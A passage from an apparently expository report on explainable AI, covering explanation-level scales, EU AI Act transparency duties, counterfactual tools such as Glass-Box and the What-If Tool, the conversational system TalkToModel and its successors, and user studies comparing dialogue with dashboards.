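| Level | What the user of the fox classifier gets |
|---|---|
| 1. Null | The label "fox" and nothing else |
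| 2. Features | A heat map with the ears and tail in red |
| 3. Successes | A set of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how the classifier learned from labelled pictures and how it processes a new one |
| 5. AI reasoning | A display of how much weight it gives to ears, tail and body shape in reaching a label |
| 6. Failures | A set of pictures that it got wrong, many of them taken at night |
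| 7. Comparisons | The same fox by day and by night, with the classifier's label for each |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | An account of why it fails at night, such as that infrared pictures lack the colours it relies on, or a tool for darkening a daytime picture to make it fail |

The first five levels could leave the user unaware of the classifier's problem with night pictures. The sixth reveals the problem but not its extent, since a collection of errors leaves out the night pictures the classifier got right. A user who sees only the errors may underestimate the classifier, as in the debugging exercise by He and colleagues. A diagnosis is more useful because it applies to new cases. If missing colour is the cause, the user should also be wary of the classifier's labels for black-and-white pictures taken by day. The darkening tool lets the user check the diagnosis. Darkening a picture does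 not remove the fox, so if the label changes from "fox" to "no fox", the user knows the new label is wrong.

Mueller and colleagues rank the levels by judgement, roughly according to the complexity of the reasoning each supports. They suppose that higher levels generally give users more relevant information, but state that a higher level will not necessarily work better. They report no experiment that compares what users learn at each level.

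The team later changed the order. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) describes a scale with seven levels above null. The scale has no separate level for mechanisms and places failures below AI reasoning. It adds exploration and interactive adaptation above diagnosis. In exploration, users examine what would change the output. In interactive adaptation, the user's feedback improves the system while the user also learns.

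The researchers tried out this scale by scoring 34 explainable systems from published descriptions. The first two raters agreed on only about half, partly because it was unclear what counted as a success or a failure. They reached full agreement after a third rater joined, but they had refined the definitions to fit those same systems, so new raters might agree less on new systems. The exercise also involved no users, so it could not show whether the higher-scoring systems gave people a better understanding.

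The revised scale also blurs the difference between the decision boundary and the competence envelope. It allows an example to count as a failure merely because the system had low confidence in it, although low-confidence answers can be right and high-confidence ones can be wrong. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend counterfactuals for exploring the edge of the competence envelope, but their examples are cases that only just fall inside or outside a classification. Those cases lie along the decision boundary, where errors are not necessarily concentrated.

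A system can score high without any exchange with the user. One system in the set predicted whether offenders would reoffend and gave short written explanations, one of which was that a woman would have received a different prediction had she been over 39. The raters scored this system at the level of exploration, above any diagnosis of failures. But a user could read that explanation without exploring anything, and would not learn whether either prediction was right.

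### Why explanation is never a "one-off"

Users usually get a general explanation once, in training or when they start using a system. Mueller and colleagues argue that this is not enough, and the interviews show why. One participant worked with sensor data that could arrive with gaps or a skew after initial processing, and had to keep checking the input to know whether to rely on the AI. The Playbook therefore warns that end-users need continuing explanation when the input data, the surrounding work or the operating environment changes.

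All of these changes can happen while the AI itself stays the same. Suppose the wildlife survey moves its cameras from a forest to a snow-covered mountain. What the owner learned about how the classifier handles forest pictures is still true, but it doesn't cover the new pictures. The owner needs to test the classifier on snow, and repeating the explanation about ears and tails wouldn't meet that need. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a system could keep track of this and avoid repeating an explanation the user has already learned unless something has changed.

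One participant's initial trust in an AI system would depend on the stakes. They would start by trusting it for simple data analysis and watch its reliability over time, but would not start with trust if lives were at risk.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act turns some of these wishes into legal duties for high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as some uses of biometrics. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider of a high-risk system must give its deployers, the organisations that use it, instructions that describe its capabilities and limitations. The required information includes:

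- the level of accuracy that deployers can expect, and how the provider measured it
- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect this accuracy
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people
- where appropriate, specifications for the input data

If this law covered the fox classifier, the provider's instructions would have to mention the classifier's problem with night pictures as well as its 90% accuracy, provided that the problem was known and foreseeable.

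Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables them, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and to notice unexpected performance. It must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, and to override or stop the system. The article mentions interface and interpretation tools but does not specify how overseers should reach this understanding. Neither article requires providers to let overseers try their own inputs, or requires anyone to test whether overseers can tell when the system will fail.

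Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus left the wording of both articles unchanged, but it added a duty. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must pass on "known limitations and failure modes", unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

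High-risk systems already on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using an older system for the same purpose, even after the input data have drifted far from the training data, without ever receiving the instructions that Article 13 requires.

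## Changing the inputs: Glass-Box and the What-If Tool

The analyst who liked to "poke around" changed a system's inputs by hand to see what happened to the output. Several tools now help with this, either by searching for a change that alters the output or by letting users edit a case and run the model again. Unlike MYCIN's commands, these tools do not depend on hand-written rules, so they also work on models trained on data.

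### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals, so that people could understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. To find a counterfactual, a program has to solve a search problem. Let x be the original case, f(x) the model's output, d a measure of distance between cases, and A the set of changed cases that the user is willing to consider. The program looks for the x′ that solves

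minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ ∈ A

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant's income minus twice their debt is at least 10, with both amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 scores 6, so the lender refuses. The lender would approve if the applicant's income were 34 or their debt were 10, since either change would raise the score to 10.

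The choice of d determines which of these counterfactuals is nearer. If d adds up the changes in pounds, cutting the debt by 2 is nearer than raising the income by 4. But incomes may vary much more than debts, so 4 may be a small change in income. A common remedy is to divide each change by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. If that is 20 for income and 5 for debt, the distances are 0.2 and 0.4, and the higher income is nearer. An applicant who cannot pay off any debt can use A to exclude changes to debt, which leaves the income of 34.

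Both counterfactuals lie on the decision boundary, and neither shows whether the refusal was right. For a lender that wants to approve everyone who would repay, the refusal was a mistake if this applicant would have repaid and correct otherwise. The counterfactuals are the same in both cases. The lender may never find out whether the applicant would have repaid, because it didn't make the loan.

### Asking Glass-Box for a different reason

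Glass-Box, which Sokol and Flach (2020) describe in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, let users set the limits of the search in conversation. Its loan model, trained on German credit records, was a decision tree, a flow chart of tests that ends in approval or refusal. Users spoke to a voice assistant or typed in a chat window. They scanned a printed card to play one of ten fictional applicants, and could then change the applicant's details, for example by saying that they were 27 instead of 45.

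| Question | What Glass-Box returned | Answer under the lender's rule above |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The shortest counterfactual | A debt of 10 or an income of 34 |
| Why, despite my debt? | A counterfactual that leaves debt alone | An income of 34 |
| Why, given my debt? | A counterfactual that changes debt | A debt of 10 |
| What if I had an income of 32 and a debt of 11? | The output for that case | Approved |

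Users who repeated a question got longer and longer counterfactuals until none were left. In one sample conversation, the system replies that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned more than £1,000 instead of £750. The applicant asks it to ignore income and employment type, and learns that paying back two existing loans would also have been enough.

To find these answers, Glass-Box compared the applicant's path through the tree with the paths that led to the other decision, and chose the one that required the fewest changes. Its answers therefore always described the model correctly, but they could be wrong about the world because the tree didn't represent cause and effect. For example, an applicant who raised their income to the threshold would get the loan even if the extra money didn't make them more likely to repay it.

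Users could also ask whether a decision was fair. Glass-Box then looked for a counterfactual that changed only features its developers had marked as protected, such as age or gender. If changing the applicant's gender is enough to reverse the decision, a user can object to it without needing repayment records. "What if?" questions can also expose errors. Suppose a model approves an applicant with an income of 34 but refuses the same applicant with an income of 40. A user who is sure that extra income never makes a loan riskier knows that at least one of these outputs is wrong. The user only needs to know how the right answer should change, which can be easier than knowing the right answer itself. However, the comparison doesn't show which output is wrong or how often such errors occur.

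Sokol and Flach showed the system to six AI experts at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and said the personalised explanations gave them information they wanted but had not got from the default one. Some found the synthetic voice slow and clunky and switched to text. The most common worry was that they could not argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. These were informal comments from people who had already shown an interest, and Sokol and Flach did not test anyone's understanding.

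They did notice that users tended to apply an explanation of one case to similar cases, although they had warned users not to. Someone who hears that a debt of 10 would have got them the loan might expect a friend with the same debt and an income of 25 to get one too. Under the lender's rule, the friend would score 5 and be refused. A "What if?" question would correct the mistake, but a user who feels sure of the answer has no reason to ask it.

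For this reason, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that free exploration cannot guarantee that users learn what they need. They propose pairing each explanation with another that corrects its likely misreading. For example, a counterfactual might show that lower blood pressure and more exercise would change a prediction of a heart attack. A patient could take these to be the main reasons for the prediction even if cholesterol contributed more. A feature attribution next to the counterfactual would show cholesterol's larger contribution. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested such pairs on users.

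Letting people ask unlimited questions also creates a security problem. Each Glass-Box counterfactual revealed the exact threshold of at least one test in the tree, so someone who asked enough questions could rebuild the model. The lender's rule would take far fewer questions, because the two counterfactuals for the first applicant are points on the boundary. Anyone who guesses that the boundary is a straight line can draw it through them and recover the whole rule. They could then copy the model or tailor an application to it. Sokol and Flach warn that people might also extract private training data. They suggest limiting the number of questions from untrusted users, adding noise to the thresholds, or replacing numbers with phrases such as "slightly older". All of these would also make it harder for honest users to learn how the model behaves.

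### The What-If Tool

Google released the What-If Tool in September 2018. The announcement, *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018), presented it as a way to probe a model without writing code. The user loads a trained model and a set of sample cases, edits a case, and runs the model again. The tool can also find the most similar case in the data that received a different output. This counterfactual is a real record, so its combination of values is possible, but it may differ from the original in several ways at once.

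*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) explains how the tool measures the similarity of two records. For numbers, the distance is the difference divided by the standard deviation, as in the loan example. For categories such as occupation, the distance is zero for a match and, for a mismatch, the probability that two random records share a value. A mismatch therefore counts for more when most people in the data share one value. By default, the tool adds up the distances for all features.

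One example in the paper shows why it helps to have both editing and search. A neural network predicted from census data whether people earned at least $50,000. It gave a score of 0.336 for high income to a person with a capital gain, a profit from selling assets, of $3,411. When the user raised the gain to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991. Trying only larger gains would not have revealed that the most similar person whom the network classed as a high earner had no capital gain. A plot of the score against capital gains explained both results. The network treated a small gain as a sign of low income and a large one as a sign of high income, while a gain of zero was not a clear sign of either.

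Search can also turn up things that users had not thought of testing. A group of MIT students trained a model on records of people whom the Boston police had stopped between 2011 and 2015, to predict whether officers would search or frisk them. The students expected age, gender and race to matter, and had not planned to look closely at the officer's identity. But in many cases, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer and the date and time. The students concluded that the officer was the most important input.

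The tool can also compare a model's outputs with the right answers, if the user supplies them with the data. It reports accuracy, false positives and false negatives for each group, such as women over 60 or people in a particular job. These figures can help users find the limits of the model's competence envelope. A lender who loads past loans and their repayment records might find that the model is wrong about 5% of salaried borrowers and 30% of the self-employed. The self-employed would then be a failure region, and the lender could not have measured the error rate for that group by editing single applications. The user still has to choose which groups to compare, and can combine only two features at a time. Some users asked for the tool to find weak groups automatically, and other researchers have since worked on this.

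A comparison like this is reliable only if the answers it treats as right are right. In the Boston data, the "right" answer was whatever the officer did, so a model that copied every decision, including the unjustified searches, would have had no errors. Wexler and colleagues also describe an engineer who compared two models that predicted a health measurement. The first had reasonable error rates, but its predictions were almost always higher than the second's. Faulty code had swapped the first and last measurements in the first model's data. The same code had prepared the test data, so the tests could not reveal the fault.

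These cases show that the tool helped some people find problems they had missed. The tool's developers reported the cases themselves, and they did not compare its users with people who had other tools or test whether users could predict a model's errors. The developers had also hoped to reach journalists and activists, but the tool requires a trained model and a dataset, so its users were mostly people with some machine learning experience.

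### Following up a suspected spurious cue

Editing an input is most informative when the user has a specific suspicion, and an explanation can supply one. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) gives an example in an imagined dialogue about a classifier that labels pictures "dog" or "fish". The classifier correctly labels a picture "fish", and the user asks why. The explanation highlights parts of the picture, which makes the user worry that the classifier is relying on the background. The background would be a spurious cue, a feature that appears with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right.

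The user then asks which training pictures influenced the output most. These pictures contain sea anemones, which fits the suspicion, but they also suggest that the classifier recognises clownfish. To settle the question, the user removes the background and runs the classifier again.

In Weld and Bansal's dialogue, the classifier still labels the picture "fish", and the explanation highlights the parts of the picture responsible. The background was therefore not necessary for labeling this picture, though it might be for a fish that is harder to see. As with the darkened fox picture, the user knows the right label after the edit, so a different label would have revealed an error. The user would need more pictures, such as fish on a kitchen table and dogs on a beach, to find out whether the background ever causes errors.

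Weld and Bansal also discuss a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, probably because asthma patients in the data had received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model was highly accurate on its test data, but would probably underestimate the danger to an asthma patient who had not received such treatment. A doctor who added asthma to a patient's record and saw the predicted risk fall would have good reason to be suspicious of the model despite its high test scores.

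### Inputs that do not exist

A fish with no background is an unusual picture. If the classifier had failed on it, the blank space might have caused the failure, and the user might have wrongly concluded that the classifier would fail on real pictures too. Users can also make the opposite mistake, as a recent experiment with guided exploration found. In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) built LAPEX, which shows a classifier's data as a map with similar pictures close together. A second model generates pictures for the gaps on the map. Users can choose two points, move a slider to turn one picture into the other, and watch where the classifier's label changes.

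Sixteen computer scientists used LAPEX and a fixed map of real pictures, on handwritten digits and clothing. When they had to work out what change would give a picture a different label, they scored an average of 63% with the fixed map and 90% with LAPEX. The difference was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. LAPEX did not improve their scores when they had to locate and explain the boundary between two classes.

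Participants also ranked three regions of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there. One region contained no real pictures. With LAPEX, nine of the 16 participants moved this region up their ranking, and four of them now placed it above a region of real pictures that clearly belonged to one class. They had seen the classifier label generated pictures with confidence and took this as evidence that it was reliable. But nobody had correct labels for that region, so it was where they knew least about the classifier's competence. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated pictures clearly and showing how far they are from the nearest real one.

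Another way to guide users is to show them pairs of similar cases on either side of a boundary. Software testers already do this with ordinary programs. For example, a program accepts an email address with a single dot in the name but rejects the same address with two dots in a row. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, had the language model GPT-4.1 write short explanations of 20 pairs from four programs and asked 27 software professionals to rate the explanations. The ratings were 63.5% positive and 17% negative. Participants wanted to see more pairs around each boundary, and Akbarova and colleagues recommend letting users question the explanations in a live conversation. Some participants objected to unrealistic inputs, such as a person 20 centimetres tall. Participants also gave poor ratings to an explanation that falsely stated that a year in the output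 went from three digits to four, when both outputs had four.

They could spot that mistake because they could see both outputs. For the email addresses, a published standard also defines which are valid, so a tester can check whether the boundary is in the right place. There is no such standard for a pair of loan applicants on either side of the lender's boundary. Testers look near boundaries because faults in ordinary software tend to cluster there, but a learned classifier's errors don't necessarily do so. Pairs may therefore be useful for teaching people what a classifier responds to, even if they are a poor way to sample its errors.

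### How data scientists misread their tools

Even a user who finds something odd may not treat it as a warning. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a model, and one of two popular tools that plot how much each feature contributes to the output. They had built the task around six common problems, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Only four participants noticed this problem. One who saw the jump did not know the reason for it but said that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

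The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but few in either group voiced suspicion. Only 18.3% of all participants rated the model's readiness to deploy as low. Most could not explain what the scores in the plots meant.

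Neither tool let users edit an input, and the people in the survey could not explore the model, so the study is only indirect evidence about Glass-Box or the What-If Tool. A changed decision is probably easier to interpret than a contribution score, but someone who can explain away a jump at age 38 can also explain away an odd result from an edit. People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. One of the 11 data scientists found it hard to evaluate what the tool showed without a starting hypothesis, and asked whether the tool could follow up.

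## Asking in plain language: TalkToModel

People who use explanation tools at work often want to ask a follow-up question. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 of them for half an hour each. Fourteen were doctors who also researched models that diagnose disease, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used LIME and SHAP, two common methods of feature attribution. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one case. SHAP divides the classifier's output among the features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff.

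Twenty-five of the 26 disliked being unable to hold a conversation about an explanation, and 24 disliked having no measure of the explanation's accuracy. One complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" In a dialogue system, 24 wanted to avoid learning commands, 23 wanted the system to remember the context, and 17 wanted it to choose the explanation method for them. Many imagined questioning a model as they would a colleague about a diagnosis.

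The professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed were much less keen on explanations, but Lakkaraju and colleagues spoke only to people who already used explanation methods regularly. When these people asked for accuracy, they meant that an explanation should match what the model does, which it can do even when the model's output is wrong.

### From a question to a command

Three of these researchers then helped build TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. The system answers typed questions about classifiers that work on tables of data, such as a model that predicts diabetes from a patient's age, glucose, body mass index (BMI) and five other features.

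Suppose a doctor asks, "What if the patients over 50 had lower glucose?" TalkToModel's command for changing a number needs an amount, so the doctor has to add one, such as "by 20". A language model then translates the question into a command in a small formal language, roughly "filter age greater than 50 and change glucose decrease 20 and predict". An engine runs the command in three steps.

| Part of the command | What the engine does |
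|---|---|
| filter | Selects the records of patients over 50 |
| change | Subtracts 20 from the glucose value in a copy of each record |
| predict | Runs the classifier on the altered copies |

If S is the set of patients over 50, and x′ is patient x's record with glucose lowered by 20, the answer is the share of S that the classifier labels as diabetic after the change:

(number of x in S with f(x′) = "diabetes") / (number of x in S)

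The system reports this figure by filling in a sentence template. In a published example, a user asks what would happen to patients over 30 if their BMI rose by 10. The system answers that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of them as they are and for 69.9% after the change. These figures describe the model's predictions and do not establish that gaining weight causes diabetes.

If the doctor then asks, "What if it were 40 lower?", the system has to work out which patients and which feature the doctor means. Unlike MYCIN, the system has commands for this in its formal language, which retrieve the last filter and the last operation.

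Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates to adapt the system to new subjects. The templates have blanks for the names and values of features, as in a request to explain predictions for cases where some feature exceeds some number. For each new dataset, TalkToModel fills in the blanks to produce 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands, then trains the language model on them.

### What the language model can still get wrong

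A language model could make up a percentage if it answered the doctor directly. In TalkToModel, it writes only the command, the engine computes the figures, and the templates supply the wording. The system blocks any word that the formal language does not allow at that point in the command, so the command cannot refer to a feature missing from the data.

The language model can still produce the wrong command, in which case the user gets a correct answer to a different question. In an example from *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked what the diabetes model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set the BMI to 105, and reported that the model would predict diabetes. With glucose at 105, the model would have predicted no diabetes. The reply listed both values, so an attentive user could have noticed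 the mistake.

### Choosing an attribution by testing it

When the doctor asks why the model made a prediction, LIME and SHAP may rank the features differently. TalkToModel computes five attributions, four from LIME with different settings and one from SHAP, and tests how well each matches the model. The test assumes that small random changes to an important feature will move the model's output more than changes to an unimportant one. For a set of features m, it computes

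Fudge(m) = the average of |p(x) − p(x with random noise added to m)|

where p is the probability that the model gives to diabetes. The system does this for the feature that an attribution ranks highest, then for its top two, and so on up to half of all the features, and adds up the results. It then uses the attribution with the highest total.

For example, suppose a model has four features. One attribution ranks glucose first and age second, and another reverses them. Adding noise changes the model's output by an average of 0.10 for glucose alone, 0.02 for age alone, and 0.11 for both together. The first attribution scores 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21 and the second scores 0.02 + 0.11 = 0.13, so the doctor sees the first. If the scores are within 0.01 of each other, the system selects the attribution that is more stable under small changes to the case.

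Slack and colleagues compared the chosen attributions with LIME and SHAP on three datasets. On the diabetes data, changing the features that the chosen attributions ranked in the top half shifted the output by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.083 for SHAP and at most 0.072 for LIME. This difference is partly expected, because the attributions were selected using a test that closely resembles the comparison.

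### Which questions reach the competence envelope

Most questions a user can ask TalkToModel are about the model's outputs, but some commands compare those outputs with the correct answers recorded in the dataset.

| Question | What TalkToModel computes | Uses right answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do you predict for patients over 50? | The model's outputs for the group | No |
| Why? | A feature attribution | No |
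| What would change the prediction for patient 34? | Counterfactuals | No |
| What if their glucose were 20 lower? | Outputs for altered records | No |
| How accurate are you on patients over 50? | The share of correct outputs | Yes |
| Which patients do you get wrong? | The patients whose outputs were wrong | Yes |
| What are your typical mistakes? | Rules for where errors are common | Yes |

The system finds typical mistakes by training a small decision tree on the model's errors. In the published conversation about patients over 30, the tree picks out 53 patients with a BMI above 26.95, glucose of 125 or less, and a third condition on family history. The model's predictions were wrong for 62.3% of them. A doctor could act on this, because reversing the model's predictions for these patients would have been right more often than following them.

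Another rule in the same reply has an error rate of 100%, but it covers only two patients. If a model is wrong about a quarter of all patients, it will be wrong about both members of a random pair one time in 16, and a tree that searches for errors can easily find such a pair. Even the rate for the group of 53 may be higher than the true rate, because the tree selected that group for the model's errors on it. The doctor would need to check the rule on new patients.

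To check that TalkToModel covered what people want to know, Slack and colleagues used 31 questions that other researchers had drawn up from interviews with designers of AI products. The formal language could express 30 of them, but only four of these concern accuracy or mistakes. The doctor also cannot ask how accurate the model is on the altered records, because nobody recorded whether those patients would have had diabetes with lower glucose.

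### The user study

To test the translation step, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each dataset and had crowd workers rephrase them. They counted a translation as correct only if it matched the intended command exactly. The best language model, a version of Google's T5, translated 76.8% of the diabetes questions correctly, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 63.5% of those about credit. Its accuracy fell to between 24% and 51% on questions that combined commands in ways absent from its training data.

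The researchers then compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source tool that offers similar analyses through tabs and menus. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with the dashboard, in random order, and could choose "could not determine". The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

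| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Machine learning group, dashboard | Machine learning group, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Right when they answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Right out of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Most of the healthcare workers and most of the 13 people trained in machine learning found TalkToModel easier. 73% of the healthcare workers said they would rather use TalkToModel in future, but only seven of the 13 people trained in machine learning did. One of the 13 said they would "almost always rather look at the data" themselves.

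These differences are large, but the tasks mostly tested whether people could find a result. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction about patient 49. TalkToModel answers this in one reply, while dashboard users had to open the right tab, select the patient and sort the features. Two questions of this sort accounted for nearly half of the dashboard errors. Only one question in each set of five depended on whether the model's predictions were correct. It was about how many patients the model had wrongly predicted to have diabetes or to be free of it. Participants did not have to predict the model's output for a new patient or decide when to overrule it. Later experiments with conversational systems have tested these skills.

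### Moving the design to text

A model that reads tweets has no columns for age or glucose, so users need other commands to ask about it. In *InterroLang*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted TalkToModel to three text classifiers, including one that detects offensive tweets. Users could ask which words mattered most, request similar examples from the training data, or get a rationale, a written reason for the label. They could also request an adversarial example, a small edit meant to make the classifier give a wrong label. An edit that changes the label but not the meaning exposes an actual error, as darkening a picture of a fox can.

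Ten students tried the system and rated its replies. Summaries of the classifier's mistakes were among the best rated, with 69% of ratings calling them helpful, compared with only 27% for counterfactuals. Counterfactuals scored low partly because the software often failed to find an edit that changed the label. The students therefore found information about the limits of the classifier's competence more helpful than information about its decision boundary.

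Feldhus and colleagues also ran a small prediction test. Six people, including four co-authors of the paper, saw a text and a series of explanations, then guessed the classifier's label. They were right about 95% of the time when they used rationales and about 85% of the time when they used counterfactuals. But a separate language model had written the rationales after seeing the classifier's label. A rationale that justifies the label "offensive" largely reveals that label, even if it has nothing to do with how the classifier works. The study also had no comparison group without explanations.

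*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate components with one language model that interprets the user's question, performs the task and explains its own output. Attribution tools can supply part of the explanation. Users can enter their own texts, and the system suggests follow-up questions, which helps people who don't know what to ask. But the suggestions come from related commands, so the system may simply offer a rationale to a user who has just asked for important words.

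LLMCheckup also interprets questions in two steps, first choosing a command and then filling in its details. With the largest model tested, this raised the share of questions translated correctly from 67% to 88%. Because the model's output is no longer restricted to the formal language, the software has to check it afterwards and, for instance, remove a case number the user never mentioned. Wang and colleagues did not test the system with users.

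### Agents that call explanation tools

By 2026, language models could use explanation software without special training on thousands of sample questions. In SimXAI, developers write a few lines describing each available function, such as one that returns a counterfactual. The language model reads the conversation, selects a function, fills in the inputs, and prompts the user for any that are missing. It then writes the reply without a template.

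Nguyen and colleagues had 30 members of the public use two versions of TalkToModel, the original and one with SimXAI as its conversational part. Both used the same diabetes data and explanation methods. Participants were right on 59.0% of the questions they answered with the original and 92.1% with SimXAI, and 80% preferred SimXAI. The 59.0% is far below the 91.8% that healthcare workers scored with TalkToModel in 2022, but the two studies had different participants and questions. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included questions that depended on earlier turns in the conversation, and the original often misread these questions.

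None of their questions concerned the model's mistakes. SimXAI's 11 standard functions include one that reports a measure of performance and one that describes the model's strengths and limitations, but none that finds typical mistakes or measures accuracy on a chosen subgroup. Unless developers add such functions, users get a better conversation than TalkToModel offered but fewer ways to ask where the model fails.

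Letting the language model write the reply also brings back the risk that it will make things up. In tests on 71 questions, between 91% and 94% of SimXAI's replies were faithful to what the function had returned. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) found more errors when a language model turned SHAP tables into short narratives. About 30 of 100 narratives gave a feature the wrong rank, direction or value, although He and Martens had deliberately started from the worst of four batches. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 extract the claims from each narrative, used ordinary code to compare them with the table, and had the model rewrite any narrative that contained errors. After two rewrites, three narratives still had errors.

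This check assumes that the SHAP table is faithful to the model. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) instead tested explanations against the model's behavior. They trained three models with different rewards to play Crafter, a survival game. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items, and one avoided attacking monsters. A language-model agent then answered questions about their choices, such as why a model made a pickaxe and not a sword. The researchers scored each explanation by having a language model use it to predict what the game-playing model would do in five altered situations, then running the game-playing model to check the predictions.

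Agents that used explanation tools in a fixed sequence got 17% of these predictions right, hardly better than the 14% for a language model without tools. Both wrote almost perfectly fluent text. Kim and colleagues then added a step in which the agent splits its draft into claims, tests the doubtful ones, and drops or rewrites those that fail. For example, if the draft attributes a player's action to nearby iron, the agent can remove the iron and see whether the action changes. This step raised the score to 46%, compared with 18% when the agent only reconsidered its draft. The extra checks more than doubled the text the language model processed. The researchers did not test whether the explanations helped people.

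On TalkToModel's own datasets, the task was to predict whether a change to a case would raise or lower the classifier's output, so guessing would score 50%. TalkToModel scored 65%, Kim's system 70%, and a language model without tools 74%. The language model could do this without examining the classifier by using prior knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the language model's score fell, while the other two systems' scores stayed about the same. A doctor who correctly predicts a diabetes classifier's output may likewise be relying on medical knowledge rather than an understanding of the classifier.

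In *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) propose systems that explain why a recommendation makes sense in the user's field, putting plausibility in context ahead of fidelity to the algorithm. They developed the idea partly from fieldwork with six nursing staff in Germany, and intend it to complement methods that explain the model. A nurse may well find a medical reason for a new dose more useful than a list of attribution scores. But if the model recommends the wrong dose, a system built to make the recommendation plausible could make the error harder to notice.

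## Conversation compared with dashboards: the experiments

The TalkToModel study mostly tested whether people could look up a result. Since 2024, several experiments have tested whether people can predict a model's outputs or decide when to overrule it. These experiments gave one group a conversation and another group much the same explanations in a dashboard or a report. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of earlier empirical studies, found mixed evidence on whether interactive explanation improves understanding and performance.

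### Predicting what the model will do

The clearest gain comes from Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*. They recruited 200 people online to learn about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants made predictions about ten people without seeing the model's outputs or any explanations. This measured their intuition.
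2. They worked through ten variations on these people. Each time they made a guess, saw the model's output, read explanations, and then predicted the output for a slightly altered case.
3. They returned to the original ten people and predicted what the model would say about each.

The interactive group clicked on prepared questions, such as which features mattered most or what would happen if one feature changed, and read the answers in a chat window. Participants could not type their own questions, so there was no risk of the software misinterpreting them. The static group got all the explanations at once in a report.

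The two groups did about equally well in the first phase, but the interactive group did better in the last (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a random member of the interactive group had about a 65% chance of outscoring a random member of the static group, where 50% would mean no difference. Yet the interactive group did not feel they understood the model any better and were no more confident in their predictions.

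Within the interactive group, people who asked more questions about single features tended to score higher (r = 0.51). The best performers typically began with the most important features and then asked what would happen if one of them changed. Both high and low scorers rated this second question the least useful. The correlation doesn't prove that the questions caused the learning, because attentive people may both ask more and learn more.

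Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with "work life balance", a random feature that the explanations always ranked last. This check caught inattentive people, but it could also remove people who had read the explanations and failed to learn from them. The number of such people may have differed between the report and conversation groups. The task was also fairly easy. In a trial run, 80 computer science students had struggled to remember numerical thresholds from a diabetes dataset, so the researchers switched to income data, where most features are categories such as occupation.

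The score counted correct predictions of the model's output, so it measured knowledge of the decision boundary and not of the competence envelope.

### Two measures of reliance

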